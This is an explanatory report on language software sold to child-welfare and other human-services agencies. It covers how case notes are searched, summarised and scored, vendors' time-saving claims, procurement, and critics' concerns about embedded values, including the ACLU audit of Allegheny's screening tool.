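# Commercial language software in child welfare and other human services: embedded values and public purchasing

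## Case notes, language software and public purchasing

Child-welfare agencies are public bodies that investigate reports of child abuse and neglect, arrange help for families and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to remove a child from home. States and counties run them in the United States, and local councils do the equivalent work in Britain. Staff record most phone calls, home visits and conversations with teachers in case notes, which are free-text entries about a contact, an observation or a decision concerning a family.

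Companies now sell agencies software that searches, sorts and summarises these notes, and some products also draft them. They use natural language processing (NLP), the term for methods that search, label, summarise or generate human language. By October 2023, San Diego State University (SDSU) had listed products for social services from Augintel, Northwoods, Deloitte, Microsoft and Lyssn.

The developers of such a tool have to choose what it looks for, which errors are acceptable and who sees the results. Those choices embed values in the tool, and an agency that buys it adopts those values, even if no one there has discussed them. Much of the dispute about the software concerns these values, along with the more ordinary question of whether it works.

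### From report to closure

A US child welfare case begins when someone contacts the agency with a concern about a child. Anyone may do this, but most callers are people required to report by state law, according to the Children's Bureau's federal factsheet *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020). A call screener records the family's identity, the allegation and the child's location, then either screens the report out or screens it in for a response. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million such referrals in the federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 per cent, according to government figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

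An investigator then visits within hours or days, depending on how serious the allegation is, and speaks to the parents, often the child, and people such as doctors and teachers. The investigator writes up each contact, including failed attempts. *Case Record* (2019), a policy from North Carolina's social services division (NC DSS), requires the agency to check its own records for earlier dealings with the family. Investigators therefore read notes from cases that closed years ago when someone reports the family again.

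The agency then decides whether the evidence supports a finding of abuse or neglect. It also makes a service decision about whether to open a case and provide or arrange help. A family may accept services even if the agency makes no finding. Most investigations end without a finding, but workers write notes about those children too. Child Welfare Monitor reports that, of the children whose families went through an investigation or a softer "alternative response" in 2024, agencies judged 15.8 per cent to be victims and recorded the allegations as unsubstantiated for 56.2 per cent.

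Once a case opens, the caseworker and the family draw up a plan. Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, describe caseworkers, supervisors and outside service providers all adding notes to the file as the case goes on. When the case closes, the caseworker writes a summary of what changed and why the agency is ending its involvement. When a family stops taking part, DePanfilis (2018), in *Child Protective Services*, the federal guide for caseworkers, instructs the caseworker to record any remaining risks in case someone reports the family again.

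Case notes have more readers than their writers may have in mind. Different workers usually handle investigation, services at home and foster care, so each depends on what the last one wrote. Supervisors read the notes to approve decisions, and courts read them too. In North Carolina, the record is the basis for filing a petition, placing a child away from home and ending a parent's legal rights, and it also supports the county's claims for public money. Missouri DSS's *Child Welfare Manual* tells workers to take particular care over items that may matter in testimony. A note therefore serves partly to aid memory and partly to defend the worker who wrote it.

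Whether the family can read the file is less clear. DePanfilis tells caseworkers that families have a right to everything on record about them and that workers should write accordingly. NC DSS is much stricter and opens the protective-services record only by court order, except to the child and the child's court-appointed guardian. Field and colleagues found that families typically don't know what the notes contain and have no way to contest them. This matters because, as DePanfilis warns, an early label can follow a parent into later stages and mislead the people who work there.

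Field and colleagues obtained all 3,105,071 contact notes that protective-services workers in one anonymous US county wrote between about 2010 and November 2020. The average note ran to about 157 tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Cases had about 128 notes on average, with a range from 1 to 4,831, so an average case comes to roughly 20,000 tokens, or about forty pages of close type. Files may be thinner elsewhere. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 73 notes per family at a large Canadian agency.

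Anne Schlegel, who directs Children & Youth Services in Washington County, Pennsylvania, told StateScoop that her caseworkers handle 23 to 28 cases at once. If those cases were as long as the ones in the anonymous county, a worker who inherited a full caseload would have about half a million tokens of notes to read, the length of several novels.

### What the software does with one note

Take an invented note, written in the clipped style of the trade. M is the mother and MGM the maternal grandmother.

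> Unannounced visit 4.15 pm. MGM Ruby answered. M works nights, did not come downstairs. Ruby moved in after the funeral, does most of the cooking. She said M quit drinking in March. She takes pills for her back. Kayla (7 months) asleep on a mattress, no crib. Ruby's brother Dean may have one.

The simplest function is keyword search. The worker types "crib" and gets every note containing those letters, including this one. A search for "grandmother" misses the note because the writer put MGM. Concept search also finds related words. Government Technology's *New Tech Improves Outcomes for Children in Allegheny County* describes this feature in the product that Augintel supplies to the Pennsylvania county around Pittsburgh, where a caseworker who searches for "death" also finds "funeral". One common method gives each word a long list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near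 it, so that words with similar uses end up with similar numbers. When Field and colleagues trained such a system on their county's notes, the nearest neighbours of "whooped" were "spanked", "smacked" and "paddled". Broader searches also return more irrelevant results. For example, a search for alcohol problems will probably bring up Kayla's mother, who has stopped drinking.

Search leaves the reading to the worker. Information extraction is meant to pull particular facts out of the text, usually starting with named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations. The Allegheny product gives the worker a list of the people in a child's notes, with how often and when each name occurs. For this note the list should include Ruby, Kayla and Dean, but it may leave out Ruby, the relative who already lives in the house and cooks the meals. Field and colleagues checked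 four freely available name-finders against county records and found that they tended to miss uncommon spellings and names that are also ordinary words, and gave Ruby as an example. For full names in case notes, recall (the share of the names present that a program finds) was under 80 per cent with one program and above 97 per cent with another. All four did worse on the names of Black clients, which a later section discusses.

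To show who did what, software must also work out which words refer to the same person or thing, a task called coreference resolution. Here, "MGM" and "Ruby" are one woman, and the first "she" is Ruby too. The second "she", who takes pills for her back, could be either woman, and a human reader would have to ask. Software will generally pick one, and the worker then sees "takes pills" under the grandmother's name or the mother's with no sign that the link was a guess. Field and colleagues tested two systems that had not been trained on child-welfare notes and judged the output too inaccurate to use. The better system scored below 60 out of 100 on the standard measures. Further training on 100 of the county's own notes, annotated by hand, raised the weaker system's score from the low forties to the high sixties.

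Topic flags attach a label to a note or a case. A developer can write rules (flag any note with "crib" near "no") or train a program on examples that people have labelled. The worker sees a mark against the note, and a manager sees a list of every case in the region where the topic comes up. *Seeing the Whole Story in 30 seconds or Less* (Rohrdanz and Roberson-Guifarro, 2024), a slide deck on Augintel for Illinois child-welfare staff, lists seventeen topics for this agency-wide view. One of them, "Sleep Safety", would be an appropriate flag for Kayla's note, which mentions a seven-month-old on a mattress. The sentence about the mother not coming downstairs could trigger another, "Family Non-Engagement", even though it includes the reason.

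The list also shows how software can embed values. Several of its seventeen entries concern the staff, such as short notes, duplicate notes and gaps of more than 30 days. Others concern danger or practical needs like an interpreter. None is a family strength, though according to the same slides the view of a single case will bring out strengths as well as risks. Somebody decided that a regional manager should be able to find every family that fails to engage, but included no entry for strengths such as a grandmother who does most of the cooking.

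A summary can be extractive, copying sentences from the notes, or abstractive, composing new ones. In Government Technology's *How AI Tools Can Help Governments Understand and Manage Data*, Augintel's chief executive, Marty Elisco, used the term "abstractive" for what generative AI has added to his company's work. He also maintained that the software creates nothing new, which is hard to reconcile with that term. A summary of the invented note might read, "Mother has a history of alcohol use and did not engage. Infant has no crib." Every word is defensible, but the summary is bad because it omits the night shifts, the grandmother and the possible crib. A worse summary would add a hallucination (a statement in generated text that the source does not support), such as that the grandmother takes opioids.

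Errors in a summary can also affect later judgments that rely on it. Moon and colleagues had a language model summarise each note and then judge, from the summary, whether the family had made progress on a given goal in its plan. They compared the model's answers with a researcher's reading of 6,031 notes from 100 cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.60 for the shortest cases but only 0.40 and 0.47 for the two longest groups, which were complicated by courts, outside referrals and children living away from home. The model was small enough to run on an agency's own machines, so the results are a poor guide to how larger models would perform. The lower agreement on long cases is still a concern because workers most want summaries of those cases.

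Last, the text can feed a predictive risk model, which estimates the likelihood of a later event. Screeners in Field and colleagues' county see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years if the agency investigates. The original model used only structured records, such as past referrals and jail data. The researchers experimented with adding notes from the previous year that mentioned the child by first name. They trained one model on the words alone and kept the 500 words that most strongly predicted removal and the 500 that most strongly predicted the opposite. They then gave a second model a weight for each of these words, along with 818 structured variables.

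A model of this kind would take "drinking", "pills" and "crib" from Kayla's note as separate items, with no link to "quit" or "no". The screener would see only the final number. For children who had earlier notes, adding the text reduced the share of later removals that the model missed from about 41 to 30 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of non-removed children whom the model flagged, rose from about 32 to 40 per cent. Scores went up for children with notes whether or not a removal followed, so in effect the model treated the existence of notes as a sign of danger.

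### Notes that begin as speech

A transcription tool produces the note itself. The worker starts a recording on a phone or laptop during a visit. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text, and a further step splits the text by speaker. A language model then drafts a note or an assessment from the transcript, usually following a template with the agency's preferred headings. The worker corrects the draft and files it in the case record, where all the functions described above can be applied to it.

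Errors can enter at each stage. The speech recognition software may mistranscribe accented speech, a drug name or two people talking at once, and it may attribute the grandmother's words to the mother. The model may then omit an important sentence or add one that nobody said. A recording also doesn't capture the smell of the flat, a child who flinches, or a mattress on the floor that no one mentions. The worker has to add those details from memory, and a fluent draft does not show where they are missing.

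DePanfilis, writing before these products were common, tells workers who tape a session to explain why, get written permission from the parent and child, and make clear that refusing has no consequences. A parent under investigation may still not feel free to refuse.

### Why retrieval is not neutral

Field and colleagues argue that search and summary tools can do harm, though they accept that these tools look more benign than risk scores. Vendors often present search and summary as among the safer products because a person still decides. In the paper's main example, a court orders a child out of the home in an emergency, the county's list of relatives is out of date, and the worker uses a name-finder to search old notes for kin. If the program misses an aunt, the child may spend the night with strangers, even though no one has scored the family or recommended anything.

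A worker can see and ignore a wrong name that a tool suggests, but nothing on the screen shows that the tool has left out a right one, because an incomplete list looks the same as a complete one. The same problem arises when a summary omits the night shifts or a search for "grandmother" wrongly returns nothing.

Extraction also removes the context that helps a reader judge a statement. "Mother drinks" may come from a worker's own observation or from an angry former partner, and the full note will often show which, but on a dashboard the two look the same. Field and colleagues also raise the issue of fairness in court, since an agency with this software can search ten years of notes in seconds while parents and their lawyers cannot.

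A worker who inherits half a million tokens of text will not read it carefully with or without the software, and skimming can also miss a mention of an aunt. Katy Collins, Allegheny County's chief analytics officer, told Government Technology that the software gives a worker taking over a case an idea of what has happened before the worker reads years of notes. If the worker then reads the notes, the software has only changed the order of reading. But if the worker relies on the overview instead, the people who chose its topics and headings have strongly influenced what the worker knows about the family. A good deal therefore depends on how often staff open the note behind a flag, which depends on time, training and habit as much as on software.

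### The vocabulary of purchase

Agencies seldom build these tools themselves. They get them through procurement, the process public bodies use to acquire goods or services from outside suppliers. Its vocabulary is worth learning because each term marks a point where someone may or may not examine what a tool does.

In a request for proposals (RFP), an agency publishes its requirements, competing suppliers answer in writing, and a panel scores the answers. Field and colleagues cite a 2018 RFP in which an agency sought software to mine its text for relatives who might provide care and for concerns such as substance use and partner violence. An agency can use an RFP to state its own priorities before it sees a vendor's.

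A cost threshold is a price below which staff may buy without a formal competition. It varies among public bodies, and a small pilot may fall under it.

A piggyback contract is a purchase under a contract that another public body has already negotiated. The second buyer saves months of work but generally takes over terms written for other needs.

The federal match is the share of a state's or county's spending that the US federal government repays. With a 50 per cent match, a $200,000 licence costs the county $100,000 if the purchase meets the federal conditions.

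Other human services also buy language software. Adult social care departments, which arrange support for older and disabled people, buy transcription tools to write up assessments, and benefits agencies buy software to sort letters and summarise claimants' files. Augintel also sells to behavioural health services. Elisco told Government Technology that in Allegheny County the tool could also draw on records from the homelessness and family-support systems, to give staff a "whole-person" view. Staff working on a child-protection case could then search notes that a homeless shelter worker wrote to find someone a bed.

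## Why vendors and agency leaders say agencies should buy

On 18 November 2025, a subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing titled "Leaving the Sticky Notes Behind", on technology for young people in foster care. In *Testimony Before the U.S. House of Representatives*, Elisco (2025) argued for his company's product, Augintel. He said that most of what an agency knows about a family is in its case notes, and that staff cannot read them all. He argued that children come to harm or go without help because staff miss facts already in the notes, and that software can find those facts. Agency leaders in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Hawaii give similar reasons for buying, and some that relate more to running an agency.

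### Facts that nobody finds

Elisco told the subcommittee, without citing a source, that 80 per cent of all child welfare data is in the notes. Rohrdanz and Roberson-Guifarro used the same split in their slides for Illinois staff, also without a source. They put names, birth dates and tick-boxes in the 20 per cent, and case plans, assessments and visit notes in the 80 per cent. It is unclear what the figure is a percentage of. If it means words on file, 80 per cent may even be too low, since notes on a home visit take up much more room than a birth date, but a word count is a poor guide to where the useful information is.

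Katy Collins of Allegheny County gives a better reason to believe this step of the argument. In an article that Elisco wrote for the Child Welfare League of America, she said that her county has "incredibly rich administrative data" but that its caseworkers still kept finding that much of what they needed was in the notes. Counties with poorer administrative data probably depend on notes even more.

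Allegheny's files are about as long as those that Field and colleagues studied. According to *Technology and Child Welfare*, an account of the hearing by the children's advocacy group C4CJ, caseworkers there have an average of 14 cases, each with more than 120 notes. Workers in Hawaii had to look through two ageing case systems one note at a time.

Supporters give many examples of information that gets lost. Speakers at a 2022 webinar on the Allegheny project mentioned a grandmother's phone number, deep in a file, that could change the course of a child's life. Elisco writes that a new worker may take weeks or months to discover a history of drug use. In Illinois, a statewide administrator for deaf and blind services used to wait for caseworkers to report a family that needed support. With the software, the administrator can search for such families, Julie Barbosa, a senior official at the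 Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS), explained in Government Technology's *Illinois Adopts Natural Language Processing Tech for Child Welfare*. Elisco adds that foster children no longer have to repeat traumatic stories to every new caseworker, because the caseworker already knows them.

Missing facts can also work against parents. Everett, who led design and research for Augintel for six months in 2021 and 2022, describes a caseworker who took the tool into court on her phone. The judge asked detailed questions about the family's housing and the help it had already received. The caseworker answered on the spot, and the judge let the child stay at home. Everett found that most caseworkers wanted to keep families together but needed evidence to defend that choice to judges and supervisors who saw removal as the safe option. The court story is a good answer to the suspicion that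 better search mainly helps an agency build a case against parents, but it is a single anecdote from someone who worked on the product, and Everett is careful not to call it a measure of success.

Elisco also says that when a caseworker cannot answer a judge's question, the court may put off the hearing for days or weeks, and the child typically spends that time away from home.

His most concrete claim about results comes from Illinois. He testified that the department knew of fewer than 100 expectant mothers in its care before it used AI, and that it then became aware of 621 more who could use its support programme. Such a large undercount is plausible. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Illinois* (2019) reports that the state required staff to collect data on expectant young people but had added no field for it to the child welfare database. When a database has no field for a piece of information,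 staff tend to record it in their notes.

But Elisco did not explain how the figure of 621 was reached. A search could also match a note about a sister's baby or a birth two years ago, so the count could be too high if staff did not check the results by hand. He also did not say what period the count covered or how many of the women went on to use the programme.

The claim that Augintel triples a child's network of family and "fictive kin" (people close to a child who are not relatives) is harder to assess because Elisco named no agency, starting number or method. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Darin LaHood, credited another family-finding product, Connect Our Kids, with an average of 30 connections per young person, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Four Key Moments* (2025). A longer list may also include people who cannot help, such as an uncle whom a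 court has ordered to stay away.

### Five hours a week, or 20 per cent

Elisco told Congress that the software is "already saving each social worker five hours per week". The figure seems to come from Allegheny County, and its scope has grown. C4CJ found it in a case study published by Augintel, where one caseworker estimated that she saved five hours she used to spend combing through notes and preparing for court. Elisco's article attributes the estimate to "caseworkers", and the testimony applies it to every social worker. Allegheny piloted the tool with about 80 people before opening it to 400 caseworkers. That staged rollout would have been a good opportunity to time some workers with and without the tool, but neither the company nor the county cites such a study.

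The other common figure, a 20 per cent cut in administrative time, began as a forecast. In a July 2023 press release about Illinois, Augintel (2023) said its software "will reduce" caseworkers' administrative time by an estimated 20 per cent. Two months later, in a release about Washington County, Augintel (2023) said statewide agencies had already achieved this estimated reduction. By the time StateScoop published *Pennsylvania county taps natural language processing to help child welfare caseworkers*, the company was crediting the saving to Illinois, Hawaii and Allegheny County together. Barbosa was more cautious about her own department. She told Government Technology that DCFS would look at how staff used the tool and at trends over time, and might develop further measures after full implementation.

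The two figures are at least consistent. *Snapshot of the Child Welfare Workforce from 2021 to 2022* (Scroggs, Kluckman and colleagues, 2025), a federal survey of caseworkers, is the source of the statistic that sellers and legislators quote most, an average of 4.3 hours a day on paperwork and documentation. That is 21.5 hours over a five-day week, and a fifth of it is 4.3 hours. But both figures are still estimates, and the daily figure includes writing as well as searching.

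The House committee blamed outdated case systems for how long paperwork takes, but Elisco said that most administrative work exists because agencies must show that they comply with the rules attached to their funding. If he is right, faster search removes only a small part of the burden. The larger saving would have to come from another function he described, which runs in the background and gathers compliance data from the notes.

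Elisco's claim that the software reaches over 6,000 staff in Illinois has better support. Barbosa described a rollout to around 7,500 users over seven months, after about six months of teaching the system the state's terms and acronyms. The difference may only reflect staff turnover or a different way of counting. Neither figure measures how often these users open the software.

### Cheaper than a new case system

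Agency leaders also like these tools because they can get them quickly. Most US agencies keep their files in a large case management system, and many still use a 1990s type called a Statewide Automated Child Welfare Information System (SACWIS). Elisco told Congress that Augintel costs one-tenth as much as replacing a SACWIS and takes months rather than years to install, because it runs on top of the old system. He also said the federal government will reimburse half the cost through Title IV-E, the main federal funding law for foster care. The reimbursement depends on conditions explained in a later section.

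This argument is persuasive because replacement systems have progressed so slowly. *Child Welfare Technology System Implementation Shows Minimal Progress*, a 2026 federal study by Adams, Inman and colleagues, adds in its full title that modern systems are still out of reach after ten years and $2 billion. According to Elisco's article, Hawaii's leaders had committed to a new system but knew it would take years, and their staff needed to find information right away. Barbosa said Illinois was willing to add a tool during its own modernisation because connecting it to the old system took so little effort. In Augintel's release, Anne Schlegel, the director in Washington County, called the purchase "such an easy decision" and said very little time passed between discovering the tool and using it.

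The one-tenth figure is of limited use because Elisco gave no contract price and did not name the replacement he had in mind. An agency that buys Augintel also still needs a case system to open cases and keep the official record, so it pays for both the software and the replacement. Illinois is doing this. *IllinoisConnect*, Illinois DCFS's public page for its new system, lists an "Intelligent Case Notes Search" among the tools already released. A finance officer would do better to compare Augintel with other ways to spend the same money this year, such as hiring more caseworkers or clerical staff.

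Schlegel could decide easily, which helps a director whose staff are, in her words, "stretched thin". The easy decision also left little time for anyone to ask what the software looks for.

### What each buyer hears

Augintel adapts its pitch to its audience. It offers caseworkers less searching, no extra data entry and some protection. In December 2022 it announced an alert developed with Allegheny County, following discussions after someone stabbed an Illinois caseworker to death on a home visit. Augintel's *Natural Language Processing (NLP) Platform Mines the Unstructured Data in Case Notes* (2022) describes how it works. When a case opens or passes to a new worker, the software scans all the related notes, including those from old and connected cases, for risks such as weapons or animals in the home. The worker gets an email within 24 hours. A false alarm about a dog that died years ago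 does the worker very little harm, so it makes sense to tolerate many of them, though the harm to the family may be slightly greater if the worker arrives expecting trouble.

Managers hear more about how the software can check caseworkers' work. Elisco told Government Technology that the company can automate "anything that's being spot-checked for in case notes today". In their slides, Rohrdanz and Roberson-Guifarro offer managers a list of cases in which no one has interviewed the child in private, reviews of note quality, comparisons between the private agencies that provide care, and a search for biased language. Schlegel told StateScoop that she looked forward to finding errors and departures from best practice.

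The argument for this is strong, because talking to a child away from the parents is basic to an investigation, and a manager who reads a sample of files will miss most of the cases where it didn't happen. Illinois used to rely on such samples together with administrative data. C4CJ reports another reason from an article that Heidi Mueller, the DCFS director, wrote for a trade magazine for human services officials. An audit had criticised the quality and timeliness of the department's investigations. Mueller wrote that such audits mostly use data from outside the notes, so they leave out workers' good-faith attempts to reach people. The software would give the department evidence to defend itself against such criticism.

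The two pitches can conflict, though. A caseworker may welcome a tool that finds a phone number but not one that reports her short notes to a manager. Leaders in Hawaii say staff have become more motivated to write strong notes because they know colleagues and managers will find them. Staff who know that software tracks the length of their notes might also write longer ones without adding information.

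Elisco's argument for legislators concerned unspent federal money. The federal Chafee programme pays for education, housing and other help for young people leaving foster care. According to a government audit cited by C4CJ, 28 states returned education voucher funds in the 2022 fiscal year. Elisco said that Augintel can find young people who have told a caseworker they want to go to college, so that staff can offer them Chafee money. He also said that the software could gather evidence on which services work and help leaders decide where to set up or close programmes. He linked these uses to an executive order from President Trump that calls for wider use of AI in child welfare, and said that the company works with "red states and blue states alike".

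Other witnesses were less sure that a lack of information was the obstacle. Lasheunda Carr, who works with young people leaving care in Illinois, asked Congress to recognise that unspent funds reflect structural and implementation problems, and to give states longer to plan and spend. Software that can find a teenager who wants to go to college doesn't give states that extra time. Michael Leach, a former state child welfare leader, said that technology could not replace broad reform.

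Binti, another vendor, has since cited the hearing in its sales guide *Where Child Welfare Agencies Are Investing in Technology in 2026*, alongside new federal appropriations for child welfare technology.

### The same promise from other sellers

Vendors sold this software mainly as a way to save time well before generative AI. Northwoods (2019), one of the older suppliers to US agencies, told them that social workers could save up to two hours a day on administration. Vendors can now offer software that writes notes as well as searches them.

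The best-known transcription tool in British social work is Beam Notes, formerly Magic Notes, made by the British company Beam. Two thirds of local authority social work teams use it, according to Beam's *Why we're making the change*. Councils give practical reasons for buying. The Local Government Association, the councils' national body, reports in its case study *Kingston Council* that new demand for adult social care in the London borough had risen by about 14 per cent, compared with a typical 2 to 5 per cent a year nationally. Social workers there took few notes during visits, to keep the conversation personal, and then spent longer writing the report. The British government also makes the time-saving argument in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

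Augintel cites no published evaluation for any of its figures. Beam offers more evidence, from a four-month trial of its tool in 184 meetings at Swindon Borough Council. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* reports a 63 per cent fall in administrative time, or about two and a half hours for each assessment of an adult's care needs. Beam calls the evaluation independent. *Magic Notes for adult social care*, published by Socitm, a society for public-sector technology staff, reports that the council produced the evaluation itself after a trial in partnership with Beam. On that account, the evaluators were not on Beam's payroll, but they worked for the council that chose the product. The evaluation also concerns adults who want support, whose conversations with social workers are very different from those of a parent under investigation.

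Other British accounts are more guarded. In Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, practitioners reported saving time and engaging better with people, but there were concerns about the tool's accuracy. Written administration fell significantly at Solihull's council during a 12-week trial, but CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, a case study for public finance officers, warns that it is too early to understand the full impact of such projects.

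In an article published by techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, Beam cited an independent study projecting that one unnamed council could save £23.30 for every £1 spent if it gave the tool to 700 staff for five years. Most of that saving is staff time converted into pounds. It shows up in a council's budget only if the council then spends less on something, such as agency workers. Beam accepts that some councils will use the time to clear backlogs instead, which may well be the better choice.

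In the United States, Beam promises child welfare agencies a more modest return of $5 for every $1, and a saving of one day a week for each caseworker. It cites no study for either figure, and several of the questions and answers on the same page concern systems for checking eligibility for benefits. Fairfax County, Virginia, offers better evidence. In July 2026 it reported on a pilot with 40 staff in its family services department. Time spent entering case narratives fell by 51 per cent, though the county does not explain in its announcement how it measured this. Ninety per cent of staff were satisfied with the tool's accuracy and the overall experience. Staff ask for consent before recording and must review every note. The county has since extended the tool to another 150 people.

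Microsoft sells councils a general office assistant, Copilot, which can turn a recorded visit into a draft case record. *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026) reports on its use at Lancashire County Council in England. The title overstates the case for social care, because the 225,000 hours are the council's own estimate for its uses of generative AI across all services. Frontline staff helped to create the prompts and built them around the council's existing templates, and the council's digital director thought that some of them became better at this than Microsoft's own staff. With a specialist product, the vendor makes more of these design choices.

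Sellers also differ on what happens to the notes. Tracy Rohrdanz of Augintel told StateScoop that the company had trained its model on about 120 million case notes and that more data made it smarter. She meant this as a selling point, and it is one for a tool that has to interpret caseworkers' shorthand. Beam tells US agencies that it never trains models on their data without consent.

Binti, which built its business partly on software for approving foster and adoptive families, makes a similar promise about data. It says it supports more than 550 agencies in 36 states. Its newer features, which run on Anthropic's AI model Claude, draft forms and case notes from recordings and answer questions about a case with citations. Anthropic's *Binti modernizes child welfare systems with Claude* reports that social workers cut the time to write up a home visit from three or four hours to under two.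 The workers supplied that figure themselves, and Anthropic has an interest in it as Binti's supplier. Families who have applied to foster are also probably easier to record than families who have not asked for a visit.

Felicia Curcuru, Binti's chief executive, says that the AI puts what families say into the right fields of a form but "never makes judgments about whether a family is suitable". Everett makes the same distinction for Augintel, between giving caseworkers facts and directing their judgment, but sets a more demanding standard. The system should show on screen where each item came from, who recorded it and when, and indicate when its output is uncertain. A buyer can check for all of these features in a demonstration.

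## Why critics ask whose values and whose money

A demonstration shows a buyer what the software finds, but it is much less useful for learning what the software ignores or deciding whether the agency should spend the money on something else. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) raised both problems in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*. They noted that companies had begun to pitch language tools to human-services agencies, citing Augintel as an example, and warned buyers to consider whose values such systems embed and whose resources go into them in "an overburdened and underfunded system".

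The warning takes up one sentence of a long paper, and the researchers did not test Augintel or any other product. They studied case notes from a non-profit agency in the American Midwest that works under contract to the state, using software to group the notes by topic and trace how often each topic came up over the life of a case. Many of the dangers they found came from the child welfare system itself. Parents with full-time jobs had more appointments than they could manage, and they could not turn down services they thought unnecessary. Under the Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997, a state must generally move to end parents' legal rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, so a caseworker's scheduling problems can delay parents who are already short of time. A tool designed to find only problems in the family will miss these dangers.

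### Choices that carry values

Values mostly get into software through ordinary decisions that look too technical to discuss with anyone outside the project, so software can favour managers over parents even though few developers set out to do this.

The categories a tool searches for can group very different cases together. When Moon and colleagues sorted notes at their Canadian agency by theme, they put substance abuse and counselling under "Medical/Mental Health". Agency staff later suggested separating them, because counselling covers a wide range of services and substance abuse involves very different levels of need. A manager looking at the combined theme would have seen a mother in grief counselling and a father who had relapsed as the same kind of case.

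People also have to decide which notes count as examples of a category, and those decisions shape what the software treats as casework. Moon and colleagues discussed cases in which the plan told the caseworker to connect a family with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating instead. The agency's researchers said that managers might not count such a note as work on the plan, since mediation was outside the job. They also said that workers often build trust by helping in this way, so the note could count.

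The measure of success is another choice. The Canadian agency wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long, partly because long involvement burdens families. By that measure a quick closure is a success, but it may look like a failure if someone reports the family again a year later. Elisco told Congress that Augintel finds descriptions of outcomes in the notes and links them to the services delivered and their funding. Under that approach, a parenting class counts as effective if caseworkers write that it worked. A parent's view that the class was useless affects the result only if a caseworker records it.

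Every flag also needs a setting for how readily it goes off. Suppose an agency has 10,000 open cases and a child is unsafe in 200 of them. A sensitive flag that catches 95 per cent of the unsafe cases, with a false positive rate of 10 per cent, finds 190 of them and wrongly marks 980 families. A stricter flag that catches 80 per cent, with a false positive rate of 2 per cent, finds 160 and wrongly marks 196. The sensitive flag finds 30 more unsafe cases but wrongly marks 784 more families, or about 26 for each extra case found.

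Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to a marked family. It probably is if a supervisor only rereads the file, but many people would hesitate if an investigator turned up unannounced that evening. Saxena (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, points out that the public criticises agencies both for harming children they remove and for failing to protect children they leave at home. An agency that has just been in the news over a child's death will probably want the sensitive flag, but if the vendor supplies only one setting, the vendor has already made that choice for the agency.

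Finally, someone decides who can log in, and Government Technology lists the users in Illinois as caseworkers, supervisors and private agencies. A parent's lawyer would search the same notes for other things, such as visits the agency cancelled. In *It's Like the Value System in the Loop*, Showkat and Baumer (2022) asked professionals what values they expected language tools to respect, but their workshops involved only four journalists and four legal researchers.

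### The Allegheny audit

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the fullest demonstration that design choices are policy choices. It is a predictive risk model that scores structured data, such as past referrals, jail records and use of public mental health services, rather than notes. Allegheny County has used it since 2016 and searches notes with separate software, Augintel. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool gives each child a removal score from 1 to 20, like the one in Field and colleagues' county.

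In *The Devil is in the Details*, Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) audited the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation. The county gave them the model's weights and a dataset with roughly 800 variables. One of their starting points was a footnote in which the tool's developers called a threshold for choosing variables "rather arbitrary".

The ACLU auditors imagine a call about a five-year-old whose siblings are 10 and 15. The three children score 5, 10 and 18, from youngest to oldest. The county could show the call screener all three scores, or only the five-year-old's. Instead, its policy places the whole household in the "high-risk protocol" because of the teenager's 18, and an investigation follows unless a supervisor overrides it. When the auditors compared individual scores, Black and non-Black families had similar shares at most points on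 the scale. Under the household policy, 33 per cent of Black households were high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households, and household size did not account for the gap. The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children. This often made the tool look more accurate than household measures did, although those measures are closer to how the county uses it.

The county also wanted to use as much information as possible in its decisions, so the model included juvenile probation records. The auditors retrained it without them and compared the two versions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a child whom the agency later removed above one whom it did not. A coin toss would score 0.5. The AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with a probation history whom the model labelled high risk fell by more than 10 per cent. Two models can therefore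 be almost equally accurate and lead to investigations of different families. The ACLU made a similar point elsewhere about the audit, writing that a tool's design can change how much the same people appear to need investigation.

Some variables count heavily against particular families. The auditors found that when two people's records were otherwise identical, the alleged perpetrator's use of public mental health or addiction services added up to three points to the score. Parents who pay for private treatment probably leave no such record. Another variable marks a household if any member has ever been in the county jail, even without a conviction, and a parent cannot change it. Families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the score, according to Associated Press reporting published by the Pulitzer Center.

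The model's target is also a choice. The model predicts whether the agency will remove a child, which is an imperfect measure of harm to the child. If the agency removes children from some families too readily, a model that predicts removals well will repeat the mistake. High scores also lead to investigations, and some of those lead to removals that make the scores look correct.

The audit covers only version 2.1 of the model and referrals from 2010 to 2014. The county has since moved to a newer version, though the auditors believe several of the same choices remain. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

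Allegheny County had already made a serious case for the tool. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the county's Department of Human Services agreed with two outside ethicists that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise significant ethical issues. The county also chose the developers through an open competition and held community meetings before it launched the tool. On its public page about the tool, the department reports that screeners used to turn away 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and investigate 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. It does not explain there how the county rated those cases. If the county used the model's own scores, the figures partly reflect disagreement between the screeners and the model. Still, screeners working without a model also made choices that nobody had debated.

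### Seventeen flags in Illinois

Software can raise the same problems even when it doesn't predict anything. The seventeen topics that Rohrdanz and Roberson-Guifarro listed for Illinois in 2024 are a good example. The table sorts them by who benefits most directly, which is partly a judgment.

| Who benefits most directly | Flags |
| --- | --- |
| Managers | Short notes; duplicate notes; documentation gaps of more than 30 days; family non-engagement |
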